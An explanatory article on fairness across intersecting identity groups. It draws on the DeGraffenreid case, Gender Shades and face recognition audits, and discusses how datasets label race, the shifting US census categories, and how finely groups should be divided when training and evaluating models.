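# Fairness across intersecting identity groups: choosing labels, measuring small subgroups and evaluating many groups at once

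## Why does checking one identity at a time miss some unfairness?

Algorithmic fairness research measures whether automated systems, such as those that screen job applicants or match faces, work equally well for different groups of people, and tries to fix them when they do not. Most of this work compares groups along one identity axis at a time, such as race, sex, age or disability. Women are a marginal group, defined by sex alone, while Black women are an intersectional subgroup, defined by both race and sex. A system can treat every marginal group alike and still treat some subgroup badly, a problem that lawyers encountered well before computer scientists did.

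### The General Motors case

Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers union after losing their jobs at the company's St. Louis plant. The Eighth Circuit's appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), sets out the largely undisputed facts. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. Until May 1970 it kept women out of almost all assembly work. Some women made seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but none of them were Black. By late 1973 the plant had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 staff. When a recession followed, General Motors cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 in January 1974, laying off everyone hired after 24 May 1968 under a "last hired-first fired" rule. The layoffs included every Black woman in production, but not the janitor.

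The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule perpetuated the effects of the earlier exclusion. The federal district court in eastern Missouri rejected the suit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). It would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". General Motors had hired women, all of them white, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the judge saw no sex discrimination for the seniority rule to perpetuate. The judge thought the race claim belonged with another lawsuit already pending against the company, and worried about a growing list of protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, though it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds.

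The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case a central example in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the article that introduced the term "intersectionality". Critics dispute how faithfully computer scientists have used the term since. Crenshaw argued that courts had modelled sex discrimination on what happens to white women and race discrimination on what happens to Black men, so the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched one or the other. She compared discrimination to traffic at a junction, where cars come from every direction and an accident may have one cause or several, which makes it hard to say which driver did the damage. She argued that Black women sometimes suffer what white women suffer, sometimes what Black men suffer, sometimes both together, and sometimes something particular to Black women that is not the sum of the two.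 She acknowledged that other courts had ruled differently, and cited a 1980 appeal decision that did protect Black women under the same statute.

Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, is closer to the statistical problem that auditors now face. A Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated in promotions. The court refused to let her represent all the women at the company because she had complained as a Black woman, so she had to prove her claim with figures on Black women alone. There were very few Black women in those figures. Two more promotions would have brought them up to their expected share of supervisors, and the court was unwilling to find discrimination in so small a shortfall. Moore lost partly because there was too little data on the subgroup to prove anything, whereas DeGraffenreid lost because the court would not consider the subgroup at all.

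### A two-by-two example

Take an employer with 400 applicants, 100 in each of four subgroups, who hires every Black man and every white woman and nobody else.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both races | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

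An auditor who compares Black with white applicants finds 50% against 50%. An auditor who compares men with women finds the same. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake, and yet Black women and white men have no chance at all. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering: a model looks fair on each axis separately while treating some combination of axes badly. (Some have built training algorithms against it.)

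A marginal rate, such as the selection rate for all women, is an average of subgroup rates, so differences between subgroups can cancel out. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men are groups of equal size, with selection rates BW, BM, WW and WM. Parity between the races requires BW + BM = WW + WM, and parity between the sexes requires BW + WW = BM + WM. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives BM = WW, and therefore BW = WM. Nothing else constrains the rates, so the gap between the rate shared by Black women and white men and the rate shared by Black men and white women can be anything from zero to 100 percentage points. Checking race and sex separately would show no disparity in any of these cases.

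White men lose out in this example just as Black women do. Crenshaw likewise wrote that a white man who had to claim race and sex discrimination separately in court could prove neither, because the employer treats white women and Black men well. She had found no court that rejected a white man's claim for that reason.

Real workplaces are seldom as tidy as this example. General Motors had kept most women of any race off the line, so comparing men with women would have revealed some disparity even without considering race. The tidy example is extreme, but it shows that checking each identity separately, however carefully, can still miss unfairness.

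### The usual fairness measures, applied to the example

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It ignores who deserved that decision, but other measures take this into account. Suppose that 50 of the 100 applicants in each subgroup are qualified. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's truly positive cases that the model marks positive, which here is the share of qualified people who get the job. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who get it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the standard equality conditions based on these rates. Below, Ŷ is the decision, Y is the truth and A is the group.

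| Condition | What must be equal across groups | Every marginal group | Black men; white women | Black women; white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection rate: P(Ŷ = 1 given A) | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Equal opportunity | TPR: P(Ŷ = 1 given A and Y = 1) | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Equalized odds | TPR and false positive rate | 50% and 50% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Predictive parity | Share of those selected who are qualified: P(Y = 1 given A and Ŷ = 1) | 50% | 50% | Undefined |

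All four conditions hold when the auditor checks each axis separately, but the first three fail when the auditor checks subgroups. The fourth, predictive parity, considers only people the employer selected. The employer selected no Black women, so their rate is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the subgroups with a defined rate look perfectly equal.

Calibration applies to systems that output a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is calibrated for a group if, among the people in that group to whom it gives a 70% chance, about 70% have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other probability. A model can also be calibrated for each race and each gender but not for their intersections. Suppose a lender's model gives 400 people, 100 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, a 50% chance of repaying a loan. Eighty of the Black women and 80 of the white men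 repay, but only 20 of the Black men and 20 of the white women do. In total, 100 of the 200 Black borrowers repay, as forecast, and the same is true of white borrowers, men and women. The model is therefore calibrated for each race and each gender, even though its forecast for Black women is 30 points too low.

Popoola and Sheppard also restate a known impossibility result: statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration cannot all hold when base rates (the share of each group that is truly positive) differ. In the lending example, all three can hold across the marginal groups, which each have a base rate of 50%, but not across the subgroups, whose base rates are 80% and 20%. Checking subgroups can therefore force a choice between fairness measures that wasn't necessary when checking one identity at a time.

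### Gender Shades and what followed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial software that labels a face male or female, made the point famous in computing. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of faces, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a classifier could fail on nearly all of those women and still have a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A surgical dermatologist decided the final skin labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers split into lighter (types I to III) and darker (IV to VI). Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

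They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. These are the percentages of faces that each product got wrong:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
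| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Checking gender and skin type separately did show that women fared worse than men and darker faces worse than lighter ones, but it obscured how large the problem was and whom it affected most. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces overall, even though darker men had its lowest error rate of any subgroup. The combined disadvantage for darker women was also larger than the sum of the two separate ones. Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter women than for lighter men, and 6.0 points higher for darker men. Adding these gaps gives an expected error rate of 7.7% for darker women, but Buolamwini and Gebru measured 20.8%. The same calculation gives about 19% for IBM and 6% for Face++, while the measured rates were both near 35%.

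To check whether lower-quality African portraits explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and covered a wide range of skin types. Error rates for darker women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and all of Microsoft's errors were on their portraits. The researchers allowed that the cause might be facial shapes or styles of presentation that were correlated with dark skin and rare in the training data.

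Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their findings in December 2017, and all three released new versions within seven months. A repeat audit in August 2018 found that the gap between the best- and worst-served subgroups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The repeat audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, and no lighter-skinned men. Publicity seems to have helped, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their rate of progress is unknown.

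The 2017 error rates are out of date, but at least some widely available tools still show the same pattern. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports tests of three gender classifiers on AI-generated faces. Two of them, InsightFace and DeepFace, did worst on Black women, with accuracy between 32.5% and 58.5% depending on the image generator. The third, FairFace, reached at least 95.5% for women of every race. Generated faces are an imperfect substitute for photographs, but such a large gap between classifiers on the same images suggests that the failure is avoidable.

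Face recognition, which identifies people from their faces, carries higher stakes because a false match can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. The US standards agency NIST counts false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth in its continuing test, *FRTE Demographics*. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the software then used to search the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 images, so any match was false. At a match threshold of 0.8, searches with a Black person's photograph produced a false match 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.04% for white people. Splitting the results for Black people by sex reveals a rate of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The exact rate for Black women is uncertain because the test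 included only 60 of them and the standard error is 2.6 points, but the difference from Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

At a threshold of 0.9, the laboratory saw no false matches for any group, but the algorithm found 91.9% of the people who really were in the database instead of 99.0%. According to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since said that it has bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

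### From noticing the problem to working on it

Researchers were slow to account for intersecting identities in fairness algorithms. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) searched nine leading conferences for fairness papers with at least 75 citations and kept the 26 that proposed an algorithm. Only 16 of the 26 methods could handle more than a binary attribute such as white versus non-white, and 7 of those 16 papers reported results on more than one identity axis. A citation threshold favours older work, so the count better describes the methods that had become standard by 2022 than the newest research of that year.

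A programmer can easily make an algorithm accept several axes of identity by merging race and sex, for example, into one label with values such as "Black female", then use the algorithm as before. Wang and colleagues argue that the real difficulties begin after that step, and they group them by stage of work.

Someone must first decide which labels to include in the data. If there are too few, the harmed subgroup can't be identified, but including too many makes the computation unmanageable. Five racial categories, two sexes, four age bands and a yes-or-no disability label already make 80 subgroups.

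Some of those subgroups are nearly empty in the training data. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 people, 2% belong to a particular racial group, half are women, a fifth are over 60 and a tenth have a disability. If these traits are independent, only two people have all four, and a model has to learn whatever is distinctive about their subgroup from those two examples.

Evaluation also gets harder as the number of groups grows. Two groups give one pair to compare, while 80 give 3,160, and some of those will show large gaps by chance. The common shortcut is to report only the max difference, which is the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, but this leaves out how the other 78 fared.

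## Which identity labels should a dataset carry, and who assigns them?

Auditors can compare subgroups only if the data record who belongs to them. Someone has to choose which identity axes to record, and someone has to assign each person a value on each one. A team that leaves out disability can rarely add it later, because by then it can no longer contact the people in the data.

To choose axes, a team should start with the harm it wants to detect. Skin tone, age and sex all plausibly affect how well software matches faces, whereas religion matters mainly when it affects what people wear on their heads. For a lending model, marital status could matter more than skin tone. These guesses can be wrong, so Wang and colleagues recommend experiments to find out which labels help a model during training. For evaluation, they recommend using every demographic group the team knows about, so a team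 may need to record axes it never trains on.

### Four sources of labels

| Source | What it measures | How it errs | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people identify | Refusals, and options that don't fit | Unequal outcomes for a community, such as in health or pay |
| Annotators' perception | How a stranger classifies someone's appearance | Annotators disagree, especially about people who don't fit a stereotype | Treatment by people or software that judge by looks |
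| Official records | How an institution classified someone | Unknown method, and categories chosen for another purpose | Decisions that the institution based on those records |
| Inference from names, addresses or images | A probability of belonging to a group | Wrong for people with untypical names, addresses or faces | Rough checks on large groups when no better label exists |

Self-reported and perceived race can differ for the same person without either being a mistake. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, cites research on Puerto Ricans and Dominicans whose answers to the 2010 US census differed from how Americans would classify them by appearance, partly because people in the Dominican Republic use "Black" to describe Haitians. If a shop's security guards follow a Dominican customer because they see a Black man, an audit based on self-report could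 count him in the wrong group. An audit of whether Dominican patients get worse care would instead need the patients' own answers. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) criticises researchers for treating race as one variable with a handful of values, and recommends that they state how they measured it.

Perceived labels are especially risky in audits of image software because annotators and the software may misjudge the same faces. If an annotator and a gender classifier both mistake a woman for a man, the audit counts the classifier as correct and leaves her out of the women's error rate.

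Official records often don't show whether a label was self-reported or assigned by someone else. Mickel examined the data behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and could not establish whether defendants had reported their own race or somebody else had assigned it. A person's recorded race can even change within one police department.

Inference usually combines a surname with an address. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has that surname and adjusts it for the neighbourhood:

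P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has a 1.2/1.8, or 67%, chance of being Black. An analyst who labels all such people "Black" will be wrong about one in three. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race. Errors can depend on sex as well, since a woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race becomes harder to classify, which complicates studies of race and sex together.

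In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues used self-reported data to study racial inference. They describe a disagreement over whether companies should infer people's race. Supporters want companies to do this to find discrimination, while sceptics say the inferences are inaccurate or fear that companies will tweak an algorithm when a deeper change is needed.

### How fairness researchers have labelled race

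Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers that discussed race and fairness at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, between 2018 and 2020. Thirty-six of the papers formalised race, but 12 of those left the categories abstract, for whoever used the algorithm to fill in. The remaining 24 used 14 different classification schemes. Eleven papers divided people into Black and white, and only eight had a scheme with more than two races. None used the exact categories of the US census.

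Only three of the 24 papers reported how they handled multiracial people. One used a "mixed" label, one put them under "other" and one excluded them. In a Black/white scheme, a researcher could count a person with one Black and one white parent in both groups, in either or in neither. Readers usually can't tell which, so researchers could pick whichever option gives the result they want.

Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their categories. Some reasons were practical, such as an algorithm that accepted only two groups. One paper had no demographic data and used the first yes-or-no column in its dataset as a stand-in. A single person coded all the papers. The sample covers only the first three years of one conference, so practice may have improved since. Still, the papers were by fairness specialists, who had more reason than most to think about how to choose categories.

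### The same label can mean different things

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether racial labels are consistent across face datasets. They used four datasets built for fairness research (BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW), all with roughly the same four categories: Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. In datasets like these, annotators typically assign a race by looking at the photograph. Khan and Fu trained a separate image classifier on 80% of each dataset, so that it learned how that dataset was labelled, and tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other three datasets.

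| Trained on | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The BFW classifier had the lowest agreement, matching FairFace's labels only 64.1% of the time. BFW contains just 800 people, so FairFace may have included kinds of face that its classifier had not seen. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For every dataset except LAOFIW, the three classifiers agreed with each other more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having far less training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets embody conflicting rules about race. But the differences in agreement were modest, and some of them could come from the lighting and camera angles that photographs in the same dataset share.

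Khan and Fu also collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two groups for each racial category, and measured how much the four classifiers agreed on a person's race. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Category | Agreement across the datasets | More consistent group | Less consistent group |
|---|---|---|---|
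| Black | 0.78 | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| East Asian | 0.73 | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| White | 0.62 | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are imprecise, but the gaps within the categories are very large. Khan and Fu argue that the datasets agree so well about who is Black because they contain a narrow range of Black faces. If they are right, a company could close the racial gap on one of these benchmarks even though its software still works poorly for Ethiopians.

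Mickel studied a related problem with umbrella labels such as "non-white", which don't specify which groups they include. Mickel trained several models on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, varying only the mix of people in the training data. The models did not use race as an input. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but the true positive rate for Hispanic defendants was 35.6% when the training data contained white and Hispanic people and 46.7% when it contained Black and Hispanic people. The share of Black non-reoffenders wrongly flagged was 34.8% in the first case and 41.6% in the second.

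The Hispanic result is weaker than it looks, because the published percentages fit a test set with only 45 Hispanic reoffenders. If that is the size, the whole difference is five people. Mickel's practical proposal, a questionnaire called CIRCSheets, doesn't depend on this result. Dataset builders use it to record why they chose their categories, who assigned them, whether people could pick more than one, and in which country the labels make sense. When Mickel filled one in for COMPAS, the answer to many questions was that nobody had documented the information.

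### The US standard and its uncertain future

American datasets often borrow their race and ethnicity categories, at least loosely, from Statistical Policy Directive 15, which sets the minimum categories that every federal agency must use when it collects such data. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, first issued the directive in 1977, largely to help enforce civil rights laws. A 1997 revision let people choose more than one race. The directive describes its categories as social and political constructs with no biological meaning.

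The 1997 version has separate questions for Hispanic ethnicity and race. Many Hispanic people find that none of the races fits. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of them, over 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race", according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024). The 2024 revision therefore merged the questions into one that lets people tick as many boxes as they like. It also added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom the government had counted as white, and required agencies to collect data on more detailed groups by default.

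Some commenters feared that the merged question would make Afro-Latino people less visible, because many would tick only "Hispanic or Latino". A 2015 Census Bureau test with a sample of 1.2 million housing units found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latinos between the two formats. But in later interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants chose only the Hispanic box on the merged question, although they had chosen both Hispanic and Black when they signed up. This is a serious problem for an intersectional audit, because the same person can be counted in the subgroup on one form and not on another.

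The 2024 revision is formally in force, but the government has been backing away from it. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget postponed the revision's deadlines but confirmed that it still applied. In December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were reviewing it. In March 2026 the Office gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reported that the Census Bureau decided in May 2026 to keep the 1997 categories in the American Community Survey, its large annual survey. Middle Eastern people will therefore stay in the white category in this survey, whose data fairness researchers often use to train and test models.

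In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restricting demographic questions in the ten-yearly census, on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind". *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports that the rule would bar questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from 2030 onward. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 public comments by the close of the consultation on 2 November. The bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April 2027. The American Community Survey would keep its questions on race, but statisticians use the census to check whether surveys like it are representative. Inferring race from surnames and addresses, the fallback when labels are missing, also depends on census counts by race, so it would gradually go out of date.

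### Why US categories travel badly

Even a well-kept US standard would be a poor guide elsewhere. Mickel notes that "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people in Australia. In South Africa, people of mixed African ancestry belong to a separate "coloured" category, though Americans would generally call them Black. A developer who used the "Black" column in an Australian dataset to test software for Chicago would be testing on the wrong people, and couldn't tell from the column heading.

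Khan and Fu note that the four standard groups in face datasets also have no clear place for Indigenous Americans or for the hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa. People from north-east India belong under "South Asian" by geography, but annotators may see them as East Asian.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, published in *Nature* in 2025, avoids some of these problems by having participants report their own pronouns, age and ancestry. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. The dataset also describes visible features such as skin tone and hair, which helps researchers investigate why a model does worse on one group, as well as measure by how much. For example, some models did worse on people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Sony's researchers traced this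 partly to that group's more varied hairstyles.

Consent and careful labelling are expensive, which limits the number of people a dataset can include. The copy of FairFace that Khan and Fu used has 71,781 faces, 36 times the number of people in Sony's benchmark. If Sony's participants were spread evenly over 80 subgroups, each would have about 25 people, enough to notice a disastrous failure but too few to measure a moderate one.

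### What wrong and missing labels do to an audit

Small error rates in labels can hide large disparities, and the problem gets worse as the group gets smaller. Suppose a system fails 30% of a group of 200 people and 10% of the other 9,800, and the labels are 98% accurate for both groups. Four members of the small group are labelled as part of the large one, which barely changes the large group's measured failure rate. But 196 people from the large group are labelled as part of the small one. They make up half of the 392 people with that label, so the small group's measured failure rate drops to 20%, and the measured gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to about 10.

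Intersectional labels are more prone to error because a person is placed in the right subgroup only if the label on every axis is correct. If the race and sex labels are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, about 90% of the combined labels are correct. Errors may also not be random. When annotators are least sure about people who don't look like the stereotype of their group, the audit loses the people a face classifier is most likely to misclassify.

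Missing labels create a different uncertainty. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed hiring data in which race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for 52%, so at most about 40% could have both labels. Employers decided whether the vendor could ask for this information, so some of the gaps were not the applicants' choice.

Suppose that 1,000 Black women apply for jobs but only 400 disclose their race and sex, and the system selects 220 of those 400, or 55%. If it rejected all of the other 600, the true selection rate is 22%, and if it selected them all, the rate is 82%. The true rate is probably nearer the middle, but the data alone can't narrow the range. An analyst who drops people with missing labels assumes that disclosure is unrelated to selection, which is doubtful if the applicants who don't disclose are the ones who expect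 discrimination.

### Finding unfairness without exposing people

All of this favours collecting more and better identity data. An organisation can't correct a disparity it can't see, and leaving race out of a model doesn't remove the disparity. Mickel's models never used race, yet the one trained on everybody wrongly flagged 39.7% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 15.2% of white ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 white Americans died of heart disease in 2023. The death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans, but no one could calculate that without knowing the size of each population.

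The objections concern other uses of the data. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) distinguish risks to individuals, whose information may be leaked or used for another purpose, from risks to whole communities. Someone could use a list of a persecuted minority's members to harm them, even if it was compiled for a good reason. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) raises the more philosophical worry that racial categories came out of an unequal social order and that a system relying on them helps preserve them, though ignoring them would still reproduce the inequality.

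This tradeoff is most severe for members of tiny groups. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 people, only two share a particular race, sex, age band and disability status. If an auditor reports that the system failed one of the two, each can work out what happened to the other. Removing names doesn't prevent this, because the combination of traits identifies them.

The usual privacy protections work least well for people in very small groups. Statistical agencies often suppress these groups' results, which makes the groups invisible again. Agencies can add random noise to the counts instead, but a change of about five people in either direction alters a count of 2,000 by only 0.25% and makes a count of two meaningless. An independent body could hold the labels and release only audit results. This would keep the labels from employers and lenders, but a published result for two people would still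 expose those people.

The 2024 federal standard required agencies to collect detailed categories unless they could persuade the OMB, case by case, that the benefit didn't justify the burden or the risk to privacy. That seems a reasonable default for AI audits too, provided that people in the small groups get a say, since they stand to lose most from both leaks and unmeasured unfairness.

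## How finely should identity groups be divided?

A team that records race still has to decide whether to treat "Asian" as one group or divide it into smaller ones. This choice of label granularity affects what a model learns in training and which of its failures an evaluation can reveal. The best granularity may differ between training and evaluation.

### When a group's pattern fails for part of it

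Within-group heterogeneity means that a pattern that holds for most of a group fails for part of it. Suppose a hospital uses a blood marker to predict a disease in 1,000 patients. The marker predicts the disease well for 900 of them but not at all for the other 100, who share an ethnic background. Half of the patients in each subgroup have a high reading.

| Patients | Share with the disease, high reading | Share with the disease, low reading |
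|---|---|---|
| Larger subgroup (900) | 80% | 10% |
| Smaller subgroup (100) | 40% | 40% |
| Whole group (1,000) | 76% | 13% |

A model trained on the whole group will forecast a 76% risk for patients with a high reading and 13% for those with a low one, which is correct for the group overall. But in the smaller subgroup the risk is 40% whatever the reading, so the forecast is far too high for patients with a high reading and far too low for those with a low one. These errors nearly cancel in the subgroup's average forecast, which is 44.5% against a true rate of 40%, so an auditor who compared only averages would see little wrong.

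Some labels are more prone to this than others. Wang and colleagues note that people sometimes unite around a shared hardship, as disabled people have, even though they share few traits. The label "Asian Pacific Islander" began in the late 1960s as an alliance inspired by the Black civil rights movement. The political reasons for the alliance were good, but they are no reason for a hospital to expect one risk formula to suit Hmong, Japanese and Samoan patients equally well.

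### What coarse labels miss in medicine

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam et al., 2023) analyzes 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients reported their own race, some in detail, which gave 26 granular groups within four coarse ones (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and white). The researchers tested two scoring rules from earlier clinical research and three models they trained on the hospital's data. The predicted outcomes were admission to hospital, a critical outcome (death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours) and a return visit within 72 hours.

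For each performance metric, the researchers calculated the standard deviation across the four coarse racial groups, then compared it with the average standard deviation across the granular groups within each coarse group. In 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and metric, performance varied more within the coarse groups than between them, sometimes more than twice as much. An audit limited to the four coarse groups would usually have missed differences as large as the ones it found.

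Some of this variation comes from how often each group has the outcome. One of the metrics, the area under the precision-recall curve, is lower for groups in which the outcome is rarer, because random guessing scores the outcome rate itself. Predictions for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital counted as white, scored significantly worse on this metric for all three outcomes, but the hospital also admitted these patients less often than white patients overall. The AUROC is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the outcome rate. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. At least one granular group differed significantly from its coarse group on AUROC in 6 of the 12 combinations of outcome and coarse group, compared with all 12 for the false positive rate.

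Movva and colleagues also found direct evidence of heterogeneity like that in the blood marker example. They compared two regressions for each coarse group. One gave every granular group its own baseline risk, and the other also let the weight of every symptom or measurement vary between granular groups. The more flexible regression fitted significantly better for admissions and critical outcomes in all four coarse groups. Even the weight of the urgency score that nurses assign on arrival differed between granular groups in three of the four.

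Results for small groups vary more by chance, so the researchers repeated the comparison after cutting the coarse groups to the average size of the granular ones, and the result held. For admissions and critical outcomes, they found no significant correlation between a group's size and the model's performance, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences. But the study covers only one hospital, and 92% of white patients and 83% of Black patients gave no detailed label. Black patients who specified that they were African, Caribbean or Cape Verdean had fewer chronic conditions than those who didn't. This may be because more of them were immigrants, in which case a finer race label partly measures migration.

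Two larger studies have since tested PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 to predict a person's risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. Yan, Bacong and colleagues followed 361,778 patients in northern California (*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2025). Au, Zhang and colleagues followed 542,848 adults in southern California (*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, 2026). The equations overestimate risk when the northern study's calibration slope is below 1 or the southern study's ratio of predicted to observed risk is above 1.

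| Group | Slope, northern California | Predicted ÷ observed, southern California |
|---|---|---|
| All Asian | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| Korean | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Japanese | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Vietnamese | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| Filipino | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Asian Indian (north) or South Asian (south) | 0.99 | 1.08 |

In both studies, the figure for all Asian patients combines groups whose forecasts are close to correct with groups whose forecasts are much too high. But the results differ for Filipino patients, who have one of the worst slopes in the north and one of the best ratios in the south. The two measures aren't equivalent, which may explain part of the difference. Still, it would be risky for a hospital to rely on another region's results for a specific group.

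The southern study also shows the danger of the combined "Asian Pacific Islander" label. The equations overestimated risk for Asian adults but underestimated it for Pacific Islanders, whose ratio of predicted to observed risk was 0.86. Asian adults had ten times as many cardiovascular events in the study, so the ratio for the combined group would be about 1.15. If a health system lowered predictions for the whole group to correct this overestimate, the Pacific Islanders' ratio would fall to about 0.75, and their risk would be underestimated even more.

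These errors are moderate. Both teams judged that the equations performed well overall, and the equations ranked patients by risk reasonably well in every subgroup. Coarse labels also conceal differences outside medicine. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) compared 19 subgroups of Asian students with Asian students as a whole in introductory physics courses. By the end of the course, the average scores of 15 subgroups very probably differed from the overall average. The typical gap equalled four or five weeks of learning.

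### Do finer labels help in training?

Wang and colleagues tested this with 2018 census survey data from California. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness algorithms to predict whether people had a high income and whether they commuted for more than 20 minutes. They coded the same Asian Pacific Islanders in three ways: as one group, as two groups ("Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander"), or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. However they coded the training data, they measured the maximum difference in true positive rate (TPR) across the finest groups. TPR here means the average probability that the model gives to people who are truly positive.

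Training with the finest labels did not always give the best result, even though the test used the same labels. The best result on commuting came from an algorithm designed to prevent fairness gerrymandering, which reached a max TPR difference of 0.03 when it trained with two groups. The researchers suggest this may be because models overfit small groups, memorising quirks of a few people, or because some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one.

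The experiment doesn't establish which reason is right. It also left out any granular group with fewer than 300 people, or with fewer than 30 positive or 30 negative cases, so it provides little evidence about the smallest groups, where overfitting should be worst. The tasks are artificial too, because Wang and colleagues had to imagine something like a travel stipend to treat a long commute as the desirable outcome. A few counterexamples show that the finest training labels aren't always best, but a team can't use them to decide which granularity to choose.

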